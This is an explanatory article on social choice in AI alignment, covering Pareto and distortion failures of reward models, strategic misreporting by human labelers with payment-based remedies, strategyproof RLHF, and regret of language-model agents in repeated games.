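Their example has two features. A majority of voters want the sum of the features to be high, and the rest want the first feature to be low, so the two groups rank answers at (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0) in opposite orders. The best fit spaces the three rewards evenly, which puts all the weight on the first feature. Ge and colleagues then add a near-copy of each answer, which hardly changes the fit. A near-copy of (0, 0), such as (−0.01, 0.02), is better for both groups because its sum is higher and its first feature is lower. But the reward model uses only the first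 feature, so it scores the near-copy lower. The model isn't flexible enough to fit both this agreement and the groups' disputes over other answers.

Ge and colleagues designed a voting rule that avoids the problem, but it works on rankings and doesn't fit easily into standard training. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) proved that the failure can still occur with more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks. They ruled it out for linear rewards in an idealized case where the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly, which suggests that developers might reduce the problem by choosing comparisons carefully. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) instead presents a training algorithm that produces fewer violations than the linear Bradley-Terry model.

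These proofs show that violations are possible, but not that they are common or large. Hollender and Kraiczy point out that a large group of labelers will rarely all agree on a comparison, so Pareto optimality matters more when the "voters" are a few principles such as helpfulness and honesty.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measured how much average satisfaction standard training gives up. Their measure, distortion, is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility a method delivers, in the worst case. They assumed that everyone's utility can be compared on the same scale from 0 to 1. A parameter s sets how strongly differences in utility affect people's choices. At s = 5, a person picks an answer with utility 1 over an answer with utility 0 in 99.3% of comparisons.

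If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about s/2. At s = 5 the exact limit is 2.53, so even the best method may deliver only 39% of the achievable average. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a model whose answers are preferred at least half the time over any other model's, matches this limit. RLHF and DPO do worse, and their distortion can grow exponentially with s when training also has to keep the model close to its starting point, as it does in practice. These are worst cases, and a typical population may lose much less, but they cast doubt on the idea that standard training at least serves people well on average.

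None of these papers names a deployed model that uses an explicit rule for combining people's preferences, though one could exist. Hollender and Kraiczy describe a related method from Anthropic, in which annotators judge answers against stated principles such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The principles guide annotators' judgments but don't determine how to weigh annotators who apply them differently. Research came closer in 2022, when Bakker and colleagues fine-tuned language models toward consensus among people who disagreed. Zhong and colleagues note that this work used welfare functions from the same family as their own.

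## People who misreport preferences, and language models that play games

Pooling opinions works as intended only if labelers report what they think, and some pooling rules give them a reason not to. In an example from Park and colleagues, one labeler gives the first of two answers 60% and the second 40%, written (0.6, 0.4), while everyone else reports (0.2, 0.8). The developers pool with α = −∞, which takes the lowest share anyone gives each answer and rescales these shares to add up to 1. The lowest shares are 0.2 and 0.4, so the pooled opinion is (1/3, 2/3).

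If the first labeler instead reports (13/15, 2/15), the lowest share for the second answer drops to 2/15, and the pooled opinion becomes (0.6, 0.4), exactly that labeler's true view. This works whether there are two people on the other side or two thousand, because the rule ignores how many people hold an opinion. Averaging is harder to manipulate, since one labeler in a thousand can move the average by at most 0.1 percentage points.

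### Charging labelers for their influence

Park and colleagues take their remedy from auction theory. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, which three economists developed between 1961 and 1973, charges each participant for the loss they cause everyone else. In a single-item auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid, which is what the item was worth to the person who would otherwise have won it.

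For labelers, the loss is a distance d between a person's true opinion and the pooled one. The developers choose the pooled opinion with the smallest total distance from everyone's reports. Labeler i then pays

(others' total distance from the pooled opinion) − (the smallest total distance the others could have had without i)

This payment makes honesty the best choice for each labeler. The labeler's own loss plus the payment equals the group's total distance, minus an amount that depends only on other people's reports. The labeler can't change that amount, so they do best when the pooled opinion minimizes the group's total distance, with their own true opinion included. The pooling rule chooses that opinion when they report honestly.

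Theorem 5.1 in the paper states that each labeler does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others report, and that the pooled opinion minimizes total dissatisfaction. The original mechanism can take too long to compute when there are many possible outcomes. But in this paper the outcomes are ways of dividing 100% among a few answers, and simple methods such as gradient descent can find the best one.

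Theorem 5.2 connects the payments to the family of pooling rules with the setting α, by giving a distance for which each rule is the best choice. It contains a slip. The theorem pairs the KL divergence with α = 0, the geometric mean, but the paper's appendix derives KL as the limit at α = 1, which is plain averaging. The appendix is right, because the average minimizes the total of

KL(p, q) = sum over answers of p(a) × log[p(a) / q(a)]

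where p is a labeler's opinion and q is the pooled one. To get the geometric mean, p and q have to swap places. The distances also need a finite α, so the theorem doesn't directly cover the rule in the misreporting example.

Suppose one labeler's true opinion is (0.6, 0.4), two others honestly report (0.2, 0.8), and the developers use averaging with KL. The table compares an honest report from the first labeler with the most extreme exaggeration.

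| First labeler's report | Pooled opinion | Own loss | Payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4) | (0.33, 0.67) | 0.148 | 0.087 | 0.236 |
| (1, 0) | (0.47, 0.53) | 0.036 | 0.310 | 0.346 |

Exaggerating brings the pooled opinion much closer to the labeler's own, but the extra payment more than cancels the gain.

### What the payments assume

The scheme assumes that a labeler's dissatisfaction, measured in money, equals the distance that matches the pooling rule. But we can't tell from someone's 60/40 opinion how much they would pay to get their way. If the first labeler cares three times as much as the formula assumes, reporting honestly costs them 0.532 in total and reporting (1, 0) costs them 0.417, so they do better by lying.

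Labelers may also care about what the trained model writes rather than about the pooled opinion. Fine-tuning exaggerates majorities. With β = 0.1 and a starting model evenly split between two answers, a model trained on a pooled opinion of 60/40 writes the first answer 98% of the time. Someone who wants the model to write that answer 60% of the time would need a pooled opinion of about 51/49, and might misreport to get it.

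Collusion is another problem. The theorem covers only one person changing their report at a time, and two people with the same opinion can profit from lying together. In the worked case, suppose the two labelers at (0.2, 0.8) agree to report (0, 1). The average becomes (0.2, 0.8), which is what they want, and each one's total cost falls from 0.063 to 0.056. The honest labeler's loss rises from 0.148 to 0.382, and their payment from 0.087 to 0.446.

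Labelers also have to accept the charges. Park and colleagues suggest that a government regulator could impose them as taxes, or that a company such as OpenAI could adjust labelers' pay. The second idea is more practical. A company could subtract the charge from a fixed wage, and this wouldn't affect the incentives as long as the wage didn't depend on the labeler's report.

But people with unusual opinions would earn less for the same work. In the worked case, when everyone is honest, the first labeler pays 0.087 and the other two pay 0.019 each. This could drive away the people whose disagreement the developers want to record.

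The paper has no experiment with strategic labelers, so it doesn't show whether people would understand the charges well enough to respond to them. Its real-world example of misreporting is online ratings, where users may give extreme scores to move the average. Labelers have less reason to do this if they don't know the pooling rule or never use the finished model. Misreporting seems a more serious threat when a company collects feedback from its own users, or when an organized group wants to change how a model discusses politics.

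### Honesty without payments

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider payments often impractical and look for methods that work without them. A method is strategyproof if no labeler can gain by misreporting. They prove that neither MaxMin-RLHF nor the method from Zhong and colleagues that maximizes average reward is strategyproof. In the worst case, a single labeler can make the average-reward method's result almost arbitrarily bad by claiming a strong preference about a feature that nobody, including that labeler, cares about.

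They also show that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with k labelers can end up with as little as 1/k of the best achievable average reward, or 10% with ten labelers. The proof turns the training method into a voting rule and applies the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. Under that theorem, a strategyproof rule must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options. This limit doesn't contradict Park and colleagues' result, because the theorem applies to rules without payments.

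Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the limit by also assuming that a model can raise or lower its average score on each feature independently of the others. Their method estimates each labeler's reward weights, takes the median weight for each feature, and chooses a model pessimistically. Taking the median limits the effect of exaggeration. If three people want weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the median is 0.2, even if the third person asks for 1. But the third person's honest view has no effect either, whereas it would count for a third of the average under averaging with payments.

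The method is only approximately strategyproof, but the possible gain from lying shrinks as each labeler makes more comparisons. One part of the bound on lost reward grows with the number of labelers, so if that number doubles, each labeler must make four times as many comparisons to keep that part constant. The independence assumption is also hard to satisfy, since a model can hardly make its answers more detailed without making them longer.

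Other researchers have also studied misreporting. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) presents a method that isn't strictly strategyproof but limits how much a group can gain by misreporting. Under this method, each group does best by naming its true favorite. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) traces the problem in RLHF to how consistently people choose. If labelers can misstate only which answer they prefer, and not how strongly, RLHF approaches a strategyproof rule that decides each issue by a separate vote. When strength also counts, a labeler can fake a strong preference by choosing more consistently than they otherwise would.

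Ordinary RLHF is open to other manipulation. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites work showing that RLHF's implicit Borda count can reward misreporting. Payments may also help when labelers are careless rather than strategic. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to older peer-prediction schemes, which use payments to encourage honest judgments when there is no correct answer to check them against.

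### Regret

Park has also studied language models as players in repeated games, using a measure called regret. A player's regret is their total loss minus the total loss of the best single choice in hindsight.

Suppose a player chooses between A and B in each of 100 rounds and then learns the loss for both. In the first round, the loss is 0.5 for A and 0 for B. After that, B has a loss of 1 in even rounds and A has a loss of 1 in odd rounds, while the other option has none. A player who always picks the option with the lower past total will choose B in round 2, A in round 3, and so on, and will incur a loss of 1 in each of the 99 remaining rounds. Sticking with either option would have given a total loss of about 50, so the player's regret is also about 50. Tossing a coin each round would give a total loss of about 50 on average, leaving almost no regret.

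A player has "no regret" if their regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that their average regret per round approaches zero. If every player in a game has no regret, their average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play in which no player would gain by committing to one fixed action.

### How GPT-4 and its contemporaries played

In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, which appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mixtral-8x7b-instruct and Llama-3-70B-instruct. In each round, they gave the model the history of losses and asked for a probability for each option. They neither told it to minimize regret nor explained how to use the history.

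The losses were random in some tests and followed a straight line or a wave in others. The models also played six standard types of game, including the prisoner's dilemma, and 100 randomly generated games with three or four players. They saw only what each of their own actions would have earned in past rounds, never the full table of payoffs.

In most of these tests, regret grew more slowly than time. GPT-4 sometimes had lower regret than follow-the-regularized-leader (FTRL), a standard algorithm that favors options with low past losses but avoids committing to one too quickly. GPT-3.5 and the open models did worse than GPT-4.

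The longest test ran for 500 rounds and gave GPT-4o running totals instead of the full history. On one kind of random loss, its regret grew roughly as the number of rounds to the power 0.85, compared with 0.60 for FTRL. At those rates, playing ten times as long would multiply GPT-4o's regret by about seven and FTRL's by about four. The trend may not continue beyond 500 rounds, but GPT-4o seems to have been learning more slowly than FTRL.

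GPT-4 handled the alternating losses easily because it noticed the pattern. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo had trouble when Park and colleagues made the pattern noisier, and when an adversary saw the model's probabilities before assigning a loss of 10 to the likelier option and 0 to the other. Against this adversary, a model that always gives one option 80% loses 8 per round on average, while the best fixed choice loses at most 5. To avoid regret, a model has to keep its probabilities close to 50/50. In both tests, the researchers couldn't rule out that regret grew in proportion to time.

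GPT-4's performance also depended on the format of the history. In another test, the losses alternated for a while and then always fell on the same option. GPT-4 did better than the best fixed choice when given the full history, but much worse than the standard algorithms when given only running totals.

Park and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the good results. An algorithm called follow-the-perturbed-leader adds random noise to each option's total past loss and picks the option with the lowest result, which makes its choices hard to exploit. Suppose training text describes noisy evidence about some options, followed by the choice that was actually best. A model that learns to predict that choice has to give each option the probability that it is best, given the evidence. If the noise follows a bell curve, these probabilities are the same as follow-the-perturbed-leader's.

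The explanation is speculative, since OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's training data. A version fitted to GPT-4's choices predicted them well where GPT-4's regret was low, but not in the two tests GPT-4 failed. The results describe models from 2023 and 2024, so they are poor evidence about how models play now.

### Training models to have less regret

In the same paper, Park and colleagues proposed a "regret-loss" that trains a model directly to reduce its regret over many sequences of losses, with extra weight on the worst sequences. This training doesn't need examples of correct choices. For a very simple attention model, they proved that the best solution is a form of FTRL. Small Transformers trained this way matched FTRL on the two tests that GPT-4 failed, although GPT-4 still had lower regret in the random games.

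Those Transformers worked with numbers instead of language. In *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents*, posted in November 2025 and presented at ICML in 2026, Park and colleagues extended the idea to language models with a method called Iterative Regret-Minimization Fine-Tuning. The model attempts each decision problem several times, writing out its reasoning. The researchers then fine-tune it to imitate the attempts with the lowest regret, and repeat the process.

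A model trained to imitate the luckiest attempts can't learn to reproduce lucky guesses, because it has to choose before future rewards are known. The best it can do is predict, from the rewards so far, which choice is likely to look good in hindsight. For a simple attention model with unlimited attempts, Park and colleagues proved that this training again leads to FTRL.

The table shows average regret before and after training, on problems where the models were shown what every option would have earned. GPT-4o mini was trained on 15-round problems and tested on 25 rounds, while Gemma-2-9b-it was trained on 25 and tested on 50.

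| Rewards | GPT-4o mini, before | After | Gemma-2-9b-it, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, bell curve | 27.42 | 25.63 | 20.62 | 20.45 |
| Random, uniform | 22.28 | 17.09 | 28.47 | 12.05 |
| Wave | 11.24 | 9.83 | 18.00 | 13.28 |

Average regret fell in every case, by amounts ranging from almost nothing to more than half. The evidence is weaker for problems in which a model learns only the reward of the option it chose, and so has to try different options to find the best one. Over 100 rounds, GPT-4o mini's highest regret fell from 173 to 144 and Qwen3-8B's from 228 to 187. Tests comparing the whole distribution of regret before and after training gave p-values of 0.089 and 0.28, so either change could be due to chance. The problems were short and mostly artificial, and the paper leaves tasks such as web browsing and software engineering to future work.

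### Swap regret

Comparing a player with the best fixed choice can miss obvious mistakes. Suppose a player picks A in 50 rounds and B in another 50, and loses 1 every time. A third option, C, would have lost nothing in the rounds when the player chose A and 2 in the rounds when they chose B. Always playing C would also have lost 100, so the player has no regret if always playing A or always playing B would have been no better. But replacing every A with C and keeping every B would have reduced the loss by 50. Swap regret measures how much the best set of such replacements would have reduced the player's loss. If all players have no swap regret, their average play approaches a correlated equilibrium, in which nobody would gain by replacing any action recommended to them with another.

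Park and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model*, turned swap regret into a training objective. They designed an attention model in which a separate part for each action learns what to play instead. The model then finds probabilities that stay the same after all the replacements. They proved that one possible setting of the model reproduces a classic algorithm by Blum and Mansour that has no swap regret.

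This setting is a stationary point, where small changes to the model have no first-order effect on the training loss. The proof doesn't show that it is the best setting or that training will find it. In a small experiment, the researchers trained the model from random starting values and had copies of it play a weighted version of rock-paper-scissors for 20 rounds. The most a player could gain by replacing one action with another was 0.063 per round, compared with 0.062 for Blum and Mansour's algorithm and 0.111 for choosing at random. The trained model's figure was 0.097 before the researchers rescaled it by the number of actions. Park and Ozdaglar didn't test the method on language models.
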